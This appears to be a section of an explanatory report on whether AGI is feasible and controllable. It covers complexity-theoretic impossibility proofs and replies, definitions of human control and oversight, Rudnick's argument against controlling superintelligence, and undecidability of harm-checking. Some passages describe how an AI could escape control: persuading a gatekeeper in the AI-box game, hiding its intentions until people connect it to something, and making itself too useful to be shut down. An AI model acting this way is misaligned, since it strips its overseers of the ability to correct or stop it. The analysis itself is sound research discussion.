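|---|---|---|
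| 10 | 1,024 | A millionth of a second |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | About 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A computer twice as fast could handle only one more parcel in the same time. Computer scientists call a method fast, or "polynomial", if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. For 100 parcels, n³ is a million steps, which this computer could do in a thousandth of a second. A problem is intractable if no fast method solves it.

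A proposed answer to the parcel problem is easy to check by adding up the weights. Problems whose answers a computer can check quickly form a class called NP, and those a computer can solve quickly form a class called P. Everything in P is also in NP, as Quanta Magazine (2023) explains, but some problems in NP, such as large sudoku puzzles, seem hard to solve. If P = NP, a fast method exists for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but nobody has proved or disproved it.

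A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. The parcel problem is NP-hard, so no fast method solves every case of it unless P = NP.

Many cases may still be easy. If each parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms, up to 50, all 100 together weigh at most 5,000. The computer can keep a list of the totals it can make from the parcels considered so far and update it for each new parcel. The list never has more than 5,001 entries, so the job takes about half a million steps. The problem becomes hard only when the weights have so many digits that the list grows too long to process.

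The same is true of training neural networks. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 proof by Blum and Rivest that it is NP-hard to determine whether a certain network of just three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples. Engineers can still train networks with billions of connections because the proof concerns the worst possible sets of examples, and because they don't need a perfect fit. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while encryption remains secure.

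### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, published what they called a proof that people can't feasibly create human-like AI by machine learning. They assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a human exists. They also allow that this program may run quickly, but they claim that nobody can find it in a realistic amount of time.

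They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has several advantages over real engineers:

- The data contain no errors and come from exactly the right source.
- Every learning method is available for free, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- A suitable program is certain to exist and to fit in the computer's memory.
- The program has to do only slightly better than chance, and the learning method has to find it only some of the time.

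In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation s. The engineer can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution D, a source that produces pairs of situations and behaviours. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given length K, such that with probability at least δ(n)

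Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the chance that A behaves as a human might. The fraction on the right is the score from choosing behaviours at random. δ(n) and ε(n) may be tiny, but they can't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in every situation, random choice scores 1 percent. With n = 1,000 and ε(n) = 1/n, the program needs to score only 1.1 percent.

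The Ingenia theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof uses a reduction, which means showing that a fast method for one problem would also solve another problem that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each with a string x of n digits and a one-digit answer y, and promises that one of these statements is true:

1. Some efficient program of length at most k always gives the right answer.
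2. No program of length at most k does noticeably better than a coin toss. Its chance of being right is at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The problem is to determine which. These cases are so different that telling them apart sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
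2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, M will find one that beats chance in at least some of the runs. If none exists, M won't find any program that beats chance. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast procedure can do that, M can't exist. This last step assumes that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, solves every problem in NP. That assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but also widely believed and unproved.

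Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They say the same of machines meant to reproduce a single broad ability, such as language or reasoning. They think building the abilities separately would not help, because a fast way to build and combine the parts would also be a fast way to build the whole.

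### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) found that van Rooij and colleagues use the symbol D in two senses. They introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly.

The reduction fails if D is human behaviour. A method that learns from human behaviour needs to work only on that behaviour, but step 2 gives it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may look nothing like what humans do. Letting D be anything fixes the reduction, but the theorem is then about a method that can learn every pattern a computer can quickly generate. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of these patterns are unlearnable.

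A forum post, *The subset parity learning problem*, describes a game of this kind. One player secretly picks a random circuit, and the other sees some of its inputs and outputs. Under a standard assumption, the second player can't learn to predict the circuit's outputs for new inputs in any reasonable time, beyond some statistical regularities.

Human behaviour is much more orderly than that. Guerzhoy gives the example of chess, where people's moves have to follow the rules. Language is an even better example, because people use it to be understood, and every generation of children learns it from the one before. Children may succeed partly because evolution has prepared their brains for the task, but engineers can also build helpful tendencies, which Guerzhoy calls inductive biases, into a network. For instance, the networks that first did well at recognising photographs had a structure suited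 to images.

His most vivid objection uses those networks and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The only fact the proof uses about human behaviour is that a computer can sample it quickly, so someone could replace "human-like AI" with "recognising ImageNet pictures" throughout and the mathematics would be the same. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those pictures, yet computers have done so since 2012. A similar substitution would even "prove" that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

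This is the same mistake as concluding that 100 parcels with whole-number weights are hopeless because the parcel problem is NP-hard. Showing that a particular case is hard requires facts about that case. Van Rooij and colleagues say that their generous assumptions make the engineer's problem easier than the real one, so the real problem must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy answers that they also made the problem harder by requiring a method that works on any distribution.

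The theorem is also hard to apply to actual machines because NP-hardness describes how computing time grows as a problem gets larger, but doesn't indicate the size at which solving it becomes impractical. The parcel search takes a second for 30 parcels and trillions of years for 100. Even if the theorem did apply to the situations of ordinary human life, nobody has worked out where they would fall on such a scale.

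Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing AI systems fail even the theorem's low standard of slightly beating chance. Their evidence is that careful tests reveal differences between AI systems and people. Those differences are real, but being indistinguishable from people is a much higher standard. The claim is very hard to believe of chatbots. By the rough figures used earlier for Block's table of conversations, a random string of 100 characters has about one chance in 10¹¹⁸ of being a sensible message, so a program that replied sensibly one time in ten would be far above chance.

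Guerzhoy doesn't prove that a machine can feasibly learn to behave like a human, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. Human behaviour might be intractable to learn for some reason that the proof doesn't identify.

### Whether anyone can repair the proof

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour precise enough to show that learning it is hard. It would also have to account for inductive biases, because a learning method that fails on most patterns may still work on the patterns in human behaviour.

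Someone might instead look for a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. With pen and paper, people can scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody can recover the pattern from the results. Guerzhoy replies that learning would be easier if the data included the intermediate steps, or a computer program for the same procedure. If the data leave out something essential, the task may be impossible but uninteresting. For example, no machine could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key used only once. Other people couldn't predict them either, so AGI doesn't require this ability.

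Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. That year, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, by members of the original group, repeated their conclusion and added that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. The article doesn't answer Guerzhoy's objection, and no repaired proof appears to have been published.

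Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an objection from evolution. If no physical process can feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then since such beings exist, either P = NP or their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such an accident. A simpler explanation, which fits his earlier reply, is that evolution solved an easier problem than the worst case.

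Van Rooij and colleagues could also answer that evolution had no human behaviour to imitate, whereas their theorem is about matching a given target. That would protect the theorem from the objection but make it less relevant to AGI, which doesn't have to imitate people either. A chess computer can win with a move that no human would consider, but the formal problem counts that move as a failure because it isn't in B_s.

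### The cost of copying a brain in other materials

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Chirimuuta (2026) argues that digital computers can't feasibly reproduce human intelligence because the brain depends too heavily on its living cells. Her argument doesn't rely on the Ingenia theorem.

Philosophers call a system medium independent if it could do the same thing in a different material. Morse code works with flashes of light, beeps or marks on paper, because only their lengths matter. In principle, a computer program is independent of its medium in the same way. In practice, nobody could build a mechanical computer, of the kind Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century, big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word. Chirimuuta therefore defines a practical version. What a system does is practically medium independent if and only if:

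1. it has a formal description that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material, and
2. that description is rich enough to account for every ability that researchers have observed in the system.

"Feasibly" means within a reasonable estimate of the resources available to humans, without speculative technology. Chirimuuta thinks no description of the brain both accounts for all its abilities and can feasibly be simulated. Artificial neural networks run on chips, but they leave out the chemical signals between and within cells, which affect how animals learn. A description of every relevant molecule might account for all the brain's abilities, but simulating it would take too much computing.

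The argument that the brain really needs this detail has four steps:

1. Brains are expensive. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the energy that the body consumes at rest, so evolution favoured cheap ways of processing information.
2. The cheapest way to process information in a material is to exploit as many of its particular properties as possible.
3. People can't reproduce a system that does this in a very different material without a drastic increase in cost.
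4. So the brain is practically medium dependent, and human-like AGI on digital hardware isn't feasible.

Chirimuuta illustrates the second step with the example of signalling with an arm. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm conveys one bit of information, enough to answer a yes-or-no question. If onlookers can distinguish 16 angles, the same arm conveys four bits. The richer code is more efficient, but it is easier to misread and harder to transfer to an object that doesn't bend like an arm.

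Chirimuuta quotes an estimate that the brain runs on about 17 watts while a large computing cluster uses about 2 megawatts, roughly 120,000 times as much. The brain uses so little power that even a huge multiple of it can be affordable. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 17 watts costs less than a fifth of a cent an hour, and 2 megawatts costs $200 an hour, which is less than some lawyers charge. A machine that needed a whole cluster to do one specialist's work would be possible but expensive, especially once the chips and the building are included.

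The cluster's power consumption also isn't an estimate of the power needed to simulate a brain in full chemical detail, which could be far higher. Chirimuuta says that researchers have yet to work out that figure. She mentions a data centre the size of Asia, but only to illustrate what would be infeasible. Without an estimate, nobody can tell whether the obstacle is today's electricity supply or whether the simulation would need energy on a cosmic scale.

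Evolution probably put much of the cell's chemistry to use, but that doesn't show how much of it a machine must reproduce to do the same tasks. Some of the chemistry may only be an easy way for cells to do something that transistors can do differently. Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists haven't settled how much detail their models can leave out, and cites an extremely simplified model of part of the cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

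Engineers can also exploit the properties of their materials. Chirimuuta notes that today's AI arguably also depends on its medium, since it is feasible only on specialised chips. Running a program suited to silicon on neurons may be as hard as running the brain's methods on silicon.

The main reply is the one Rapaport made to Landgrebe and Smith, that AGI doesn't have to work the way a brain does. Van Rooij and colleagues agree that different processes can produce the same behavior, although they use this point to warn against inferring how the mind works from what it does. For example, there are many methods for sorting a list, and brains, computers or even water pipes could carry them out, so a machine could sort a list without using the method a person uses.

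Chirimuuta's conclusion is compatible with this reply. She uses "human-like AGI" to mean a digital system that approximates the brain's methods and has the full set of human abilities, including consciousness and understanding. She doesn't rule out that neural networks have, or will have, an "alien form of information processing" that deserves to be called intelligence. If such a system could do every task a human can, it would be an AGI as this report defines it.

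The argument is a stronger objection to the claim that brain emulation could produce AGI. If a faithful emulation needs detailed chemistry, simplified neurons won't be enough, however many of them a supercomputer can run. People might then have to build human-like intelligence out of living tissue, which Chirimuuta considers unrealistic at present but doesn't rule out.

### The kind of impossibility at stake

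Neither argument could show that AGI is logically impossible, because van Rooij and colleagues assume that the right program exists, and Chirimuuta starts from brains that already work.

A repaired Ingenia theorem would show that learning human-like behaviour from examples is practically impossible. Faster computers would barely help, just as doubling a computer's speed adds only one parcel to the search. If learning at human scale needed more time and energy than the universe has available, this way of building AGI would be physically impossible too. The result would still depend on the unproved assumption about NP. It would also apply only to learning from samples of behaviour, so it wouldn't rule out copying a brain from scans of its structure. The published proof shows only that, under the same assumption, no fast method can learn every pattern that a computer can quickly generate.

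If Chirimuuta's argument succeeded, it would show that running a human-like mind on digital chips is impossible in practice. Cheaper energy or a new kind of hardware could change that, unless the missing estimates turned out to be too large for any physical computer to meet.

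## What controlling such a system means, and whether the definition rules it out

None of the arguments so far shows that AGI is impossible, so it matters whether people could control one. Controlling an AGI means being able to direct, correct and stop it, even when it would otherwise do something else. An AGI that happened to do what people wanted would not be under their control if they lacked this ability.

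### Control, alignment, oversight and prediction

A system is aligned if its aims match what people want. A guard dog that wants to bite its owner is under control while its chain holds, but it isn't aligned. An adult daughter who phones her parents every Sunday because she enjoys it is aligned with their wishes, but they don't control her.

Control also differs from prediction. Astronomers can predict an eclipse but can't stop it. A father can pick up his two-year-old even when he can't predict what she will do next. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly separates three human abilities. Comprehension means understanding how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction means conveying to it what it should do. Control means keeping or regaining hold of the situation when the usual ways of understanding and instructing the system fail. Unplugging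 the machine is the clearest example, because it overrides every other instruction.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, asks in the executive summary of *Keep the Future Human* (2025) how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. The father can control his daughter because he knows what she can't do, such as outrun him or unlock the front door. So control requires some prediction, but mostly of what a system can do rather than what it will choose to do. Even what it can do may be hard to predict if the system is more capable than its makers.

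Lawmakers more often ask for "human oversight" than "control". In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for what people do before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" for reviewing its work afterwards or setting policy for it. A device that stops a lorry from going faster than 90 kilometres an hour is control, and a speeding fine that arrives two weeks later is oversight. Other writers draw the line elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, counts watching a system in real time and overriding it as oversight. A later review is little help if the first serious failure is irreversible, and an alarm can help prevent a failure only if someone can act on it.

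### Two accounts of control

Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, gives five conditions for "meaningful human control" of an AI system:

1. People can understand the system.
2. They can change its goals.
3. They can set limits on its behaviour.
4. They can override its decisions.
5. They can shut it down in an emergency.

The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. Their version, like Aguirre's, requires understanding and the power to intervene. It also requires that people be able to trace responsibility for what the machine does to some person, which gives somebody a reason to stop the machine but doesn't itself stop it.

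*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of the people rather than the machine. People are in control, by this definition, if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the result wasn't certain anyway. The sun reliably rises every morning, but nobody controls it, because it would rise anyway. A lottery winner isn't in control either, because nobody can win reliably without cheating.

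Chin and colleagues give four requirements for this kind of control. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The goals of the people and machines involved must fit together well enough. People also need what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough different responses, strong and quick enough, to deal with whatever gets in the way. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety, as does a thermostat that checks the temperature once a year.

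### Testing the accounts on four cases

| | Expert employee | Horse | Autopilot | Loyal system nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand it | Partly | Partly | Yes | Hardly |
| Change its goals | Partly | Partly | Yes | Only if it agrees |
| Set limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it agrees |
| Override its decisions | Yes | Usually | Yes | Only if it agrees |
| Shut it down | Yes, by dismissal | Usually | Yes, if a pilot can take over | No |
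| People reliably get what they want | Usually | Usually | Yes | Yes, while it stays loyal |

People can control someone whose work they only partly understand. A hospital manager can't follow a brain surgeon's reasons for choosing one route to a tumour over another, but can decide which patients the hospital treats, limit the surgeon's hours, cancel an operation and ask a second surgeon for an opinion. Chin and colleagues similarly describe a delivery company that sets routes, schedules and bonuses, and leaves the driving to the drivers. So Aguirre's first condition has to be a matter of degree.

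But employers can control the surgeon partly because the surgeon needs a salary and a licence, and could go to prison. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Rudnick (2019) quotes in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, points out that a digital mind with copies of itself in many places would have little to fear from any penalty. People would have to rely more on direct limits on such a system than they do with employees.

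**A horse and its rider.** A horse is far stronger than its rider and has wishes of its own. The rider can turn it away from the grass without making it stop wanting grass, and now and then it bolts. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, thinks people should expect about this much from AGI and no more. Minai's standard, bounded alignment, requires an agent's behaviour to be almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as the behaviour of decent people and trained animals is. The argument runs as follows:

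1. To be useful in a complicated world, an AGI needs autonomy, creativity, goals it sets for itself along the way, and the ability to keep learning.
2. The same abilities would let it deceive, disobey and do harm, and further learning could erase whatever good behaviour it started with.
3. So complete alignment and near-total control are incompatible with general intelligence, even in principle.

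The first two steps are plausible, but a system that can disobey won't necessarily do so, and the conclusion rules out only something much more demanding than control as defined here. A rider can control a horse without directing its every muscle, and a fence can contain the horse whatever it has learned.

Bounded alignment may be too low a standard for machines in wide use. Suppose a million agents each make a thousand decisions a day, and 99.999 percent of the decisions are acceptable. That leaves 10,000 unacceptable ones every day. Most might be trivial, but a standard of "almost always" doesn't limit how bad the exceptions can be. The horse example is also less reassuring than it seems, because riders are more intelligent than horses. Minai accepts that if AGI agents become much more intelligent than people, people may be no more able to shape their attitudes than chimpanzees are to shape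 ours.

Liu and Xu describe how autopilots and electronic flight controls turned pilots from operators into people who set boundaries and let the machine handle the details. A machine can be under control even if it is too fast for anyone to supervise. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an engine's fuel injection pumps, which engineers control by fixing the limits in advance. This works because engineers can describe every relevant situation beforehand. Nobody can do that for an AGI, which by definition has to handle as wide a variety of situations as people do. People could still limit its access to things such as bank accounts or laboratory equipment without foreseeing everything it might try.

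Putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee control. Manheim and Homewood warn of systems in which somebody's job is to approve whatever the computer outputs, and the design leaves them no room for real judgement.

A pilot who switches off the autopilot must be able to fly the plane. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this problem on a larger scale, where an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to run essential services without it. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of shutdown, shows that even an agent that obeys every order to stop can avoid shutdown by making itself so useful that no sensible person would give the order.

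Aguirre illustrates how a system could be loyal and still be impossible for anyone to stop. He asks the reader to imagine being a newly made AGI devoted to carrying out the will of its creator, a potted fern. The fern has left some notes and can answer one question a week, so the AGI has to make nearly all the decisions itself, however loyal it is.

Aguirre's other comparison is with a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of the company's speed. While the boss sleeps for eight hours, the staff work 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that the staff develop well-meaning ways to work around someone so slow and so seldom available. The boss can lose control without anyone rebelling. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a system does look after people's welfare and a human veto formally exists, but nobody could use it.

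On Chin and colleagues' account, people are in control if their loyal machine gets them whatever they ask for and they can change their minds, but Aguirre's account would not count them as in control here, because they can't shut the machine down. Chin and colleagues are right that people mostly care about getting what they want, and a machine that nobody can stop may serve them well for a long time. But if its loyalty ever failed, or it misunderstood them, they would have no remedy. Aguirre's conditions are the better test of whether people could correct a mistake, as long as "can override" and "can shut down" mean that people could do so in practice and without unbearable losses.

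### Rudnick's argument

Rudnick argues that control of a superintelligence is impossible in the strictest sense, because it contradicts what the word "superintelligence" means. In a shortened form, the argument is:

1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who solves the problem of controlling it can in some way limit what it can do.
3. Anyone who can limit what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
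4. Suppose humans solve the problem. Then at least one human is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
5. That contradicts the first premise, so humans can't solve the problem.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is part of the definition, but the third is not, because the definition doesn't mention limits. Since Rudnick claims a logical impossibility, one coherent counterexample is enough to refute the third premise.

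### The fungus and the ant

Rudnick himself raises an awkward example, the fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which infects an ant and makes it bite into a leaf high up in a tree. The fungus then grows out of the ant's body and infects other ants. Researchers found the fungus in the ants' muscles but not in their brains, so it seems to move the ant directly without changing what the ant wants. The fungus limits the ant completely even though it is less intelligent than the ant.

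Rudnick replies that the premise is only about superintelligences, and an ant is not one. This keeps the ant from disproving the premise, but it gives no reason to think the premise is true. Rudnick admits that nobody knows why superintelligences should be different, but suggests that above some threshold of intelligence, limits may work only if whoever sets them is intelligent enough. Rudnick compares this to consciousness, which seems to appear in creatures with enough brain power. The suggestion may be right, but it is a guess about how the world works, and a guess that needs evidence can't establish that something is contradictory.

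Rudnick's evidence is a game that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played twice. He played an AI locked in a box, talking by text with a gatekeeper who would get $10 for not letting him out. Both gatekeepers let him out. Rudnick reasons that if a person can do that, so can a superintelligence. This is a good reason not to give one person the power to release an AI, but it is weak evidence about whether an AI could escape a box that the person talking to it cannot open.

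Rudnick also compares controlling a superintelligence to playing the chess program AlphaZero, which nobody can beat in a fair game, with the whole world as the board. Rudnick grants that a person might beat AlphaZero with days for each move against its minutes, or with help from a stronger computer, but calls these cheating. Yet Rudnick says the only rules in the contest over control are the laws of physics, and those laws don't require a fair start. A novice who has learned one simple method can win with a king and queen against AlphaZero with a lone king, because AlphaZero has no good moves left. People who build a machine choose its starting position by deciding what hardware it runs on, what it is connected to and who can cut the power.

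### Whether "thinks better" entails "cannot be limited"

In one hypothetical case, a superintelligence runs on a computer in a sealed room whose only connection to the outside is a power cable. It can out-think everyone on every subject, but a caretaker unplugs it after ten minutes. The caretaker has limited what the system can do, and this scenario involves no contradiction, so the third premise does not hold in every possible case.

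A superintelligence would also be better than any human at escaping, because planning and persuasion are forms of thinking. But being better than everyone at something doesn't mean being able to do it in all circumstances, just as the best swimmer in the world can't swim across the Pacific.

Ashby's law of requisite variety would help Rudnick only if different moves by a superintelligence needed different responses. In its simplest form, the law covers D possible disturbances and R possible responses, where the same response never gives the same result for two different disturbances. There are then at least D/R different results, so anyone who wants a single result needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. A superintelligence could think of far more moves than people could think of replies to, but some responses work against many moves at once. Cutting the power, for example,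 defeats every plan that still needs power, including plans that nobody has foreseen.

This doesn't make the sealed room a good way to control a useful machine. A superintelligence that communicates nothing is useless, and once people act on its answers, it can affect the world. It might also hide its intentions until people had connected it to something. How much use people could get from it before the limits failed is a practical question, and Rudnick's pessimism about that may be justified.

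The argument would also hold if "superintelligence" meant a machine that can escape any limit humans set, because such a machine is uncontrollable by definition. But people would still have to find out whether a machine that far outperforms them at thinking can escape any limit they set, which was the original question.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the related claim that less intelligent agents can't *permanently* control more intelligent ones. This is more plausible because it allows for limits that work temporarily, but it still needs evidence about how long such limits last and what weakens them. Aguirre calls control of superintelligence essentially unattainable on the present course, but stops short of calling it logically impossible. He grants that people might achieve it by extending systems slowly and carefully, with mathematical proofs of how they will behave. How much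 such proofs can establish is a separate problem.

### Limits built in beforehand

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom propose setting the limits while the system is no more intelligent than people, in a way that preserves them as it improves. A system judges any change to itself by the goals it has now. Gandhi didn't want to kill, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to. In the same way, an AI whose goal was for people to be happy would have no reason to change that goal, however intelligent it became.

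Rudnick agrees that this would refute the third premise as it stands. So would a superintelligence that simply consented to a limit. The reply is to change the premise so that it covers only *significant* limits, which must meet two conditions:

- The limit wouldn't exist without human intervention. This excludes the speed of light, which limits every machine.
- The limit lasts as long as the superintelligence does.

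Rudnick argues that early goals fail the second condition because they last only while the system wants to keep them. Brain damage might have changed Gandhi's moral judgements, and a cosmic ray could change a machine's goals by flipping a bit in its computer.

These examples show that nobody can *guarantee* that an early goal will last. To show that control is logically impossible, Rudnick would have to show that the goal *can't* last. If there is any possible case in which it survives until the machine is scrapped, humans have set a significant limit in that case. Nothing would meet a standard of control that required a guarantee. A cosmic ray could upset the computer in a car's brakes, but drivers still control their cars. A cosmic ray could also upset a limit imposed by an even more intelligent machine, yet Rudnick accepts that such a machine could control a superintelligence.

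Still, Rudnick's answer is partly right. A limit that a machine can drop at any time is closer to alignment than to control. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a superintelligence that accepts correction is accepting constraints it could overcome. People would be relying on its willingness to be corrected.

Such a wish is at least coherent. In the forum discussion *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, one participant describes a machine that could manipulate people but doesn't want to, and that carries out their requests in the spirit in which they make them. In *Ant Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants want, as the ants themselves understand it. In one version of the story, the humans fail to stop a disease that they could have stopped if they had spent some time learning about the world, so a capable system that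 keeps to its controllers' ideas may be obedient but not very helpful.

Whether a real machine would keep accepting correction depends on its goals and its beliefs about the people correcting it. Researchers study this with models such as the off-switch game.

### Machines that only equal people

Rudnick's argument doesn't apply to an AGI that only matches humans, and Rudnick doesn't claim that it does. Someone who limits such a machine can be as intelligent as it is, so the third premise wouldn't lead to a contradiction even if it covered AGI. People already limit one another with locks, contracts, passwords and police.

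A machine that matched the best specialist in every field would be more capable overall than any single person. But some human could still do each task equally well, and the controller can be a group. Banks already employ programmers, auditors and guards to control systems that none of them could manage alone.

This is not very reassuring, because machines have advantages that a comparison of intelligence leaves out. A program only as good as one skilled hacker could run as a thousand copies, day and night. People can control other people partly because no one can copy themselves or work without sleep.

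### When the task is AI research

AI research is a human task, so an AGI could do it. In 1965, Good described how this could lead to superintelligence. An ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design one better still. He called the result an intelligence explosion, and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

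Good's machine far surpasses people, whereas an AGI that only equals them would at first just add to the number of researchers, though possibly by a lot. Ten thousand copies of a good researcher, each working at ten times human speed, would do the work of 100,000 researchers if the work could be divided among them without loss.

How fast things would then go depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose the first redesign takes a time T, and each new system does research g times as fast as the one before it. The total time for any number of redesigns is less than

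T(1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = Tg/(g − 1).

If the first redesign takes a year and each system is twice as fast as the last, the redesigns take 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, so infinitely many would fit into two years, which is physically impossible. If every redesign also needs three months of experiments that faster thinking can't shorten, research speed still eventually doubles about every three months. But if ideas get harder to find, research speed can level off. Suppose the first redesign makes research 50 percent faster, the next 25 percent, the next 12.5 percent and so on. Research then never reaches 2.4 times its starting speed.

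The definition of AGI allows for an intelligence explosion but doesn't imply one. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, calls a sudden explosion a hard takeoff and a gradual one a soft takeoff. Rudnick cites Bostrom's fast scenario, in which a system goes from human level to superintelligence in less than a day. Aguirre expects a runaway once AI systems match human AI researchers, and thinks it may already have begun.

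An AGI that people control could therefore produce a superintelligence that nobody controls. To prevent that, people would have to limit what the AGI does in AI research. This is possible even if Rudnick's argument is right, since the argument doesn't rule out humans limiting a machine that is no more intelligent than they are. But limiting AGI might not be enough. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, holds that the direct path to an intelligence explosion doesn't rely on AGI agents. More specialised systems that automate parts of AI research could also lead to one.

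### When the task is supervision

Supervision is also a human task. People read logs, test programs, look for fraud and decide when to shut something down. If a human can supervise an AGI, another AGI can do it at least as well, and probably faster than any person could. This would help the slow chief executive, who could appoint a deputy as fast as the company.

Someone then has to supervise the supervisor. People might control one system, which controls a more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. If each link has a 95 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, a chain of five has about a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵). Having several supervisors check the same work is more reliable if their errors are independent. If each of three supervisors misses a tenth of all violations, all three miss only one in a thousand. But three copies of the same program probably have the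 same blind spots, and could then miss the same tenth.

By definition, an AGI can do any task *a human can do*. If no human can supervise a superintelligence, the definition doesn't imply that an AGI can. A person at the start of the chain of supervisors still has to be able to tell whether the first one is doing its job, and to replace it if it isn't.

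## What undecidability proves about checking an AI for safety

An AI would be easier to control if people could check, before switching it on, whether it would ever do harm. Some computer scientists argue that no such check can be perfect and conclude that people can't fully control a superintelligence. Their argument rests on a theorem Turing proved in 1936 about whether programs stop.

### The halting problem

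The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. For example, a program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while one that counts up from one until it reaches a negative number runs forever. Running a program isn't enough to find out, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose someone had written one, called H, that always gives the right answer, either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H to write a contrary program, C:

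1. Take the text of any program p.
2. Use H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text.
3. If the answer is "stops", loop forever. If the answer is "runs forever", stop.

When C runs with its own text as input, it loops forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no program can always be right about whether a program will stop.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if it covers infinitely many cases and no single procedure answers all of them correctly. A single case is never undecidable. For example, a given program either stops or runs forever, so a procedure that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "runs forever" must give the right answer for that program, though people may not know which one does. Anyone deciding whether to switch on an AI has to check one particular program rather than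 every possible program.

### A program that does harm if a search succeeds

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply Turing's result to safety in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a perfect harm-checker, Harm(R, D), that always finishes without harming anyone and returns TRUE if running program R on input D would harm people, and FALSE otherwise. Another program, Control(R, D), blocks R if the answer is TRUE and lets it run otherwise.

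They then describe a program called HaltHarm(T, I), which has two lines:

1. Run program T on input I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and then finishes.

The first line harms nobody because T has no connection to the outside world. The computer reaches the second line only if T stops. HaltHarm is therefore harmful if and only if T stops.

For example, let T search for three whole numbers, positive or negative, whose cubes add up to 114. It tries every combination of numbers up to 1 in size, then up to 2, and so on, and stops if it finds a solution. The same search for 29 would soon find 3³ + 1³ + 1³. Mathematicians didn't find a solution for 42 until 2019, and each of its three numbers has 17 digits. As of October 2026, neither people nor AI had found a solution for 114, according to *তিনটি ঘনসংখ্যার যোগফল কীভাবে ১১৪ হবে*, an article in the Bengali science magazine Bigganchinta.

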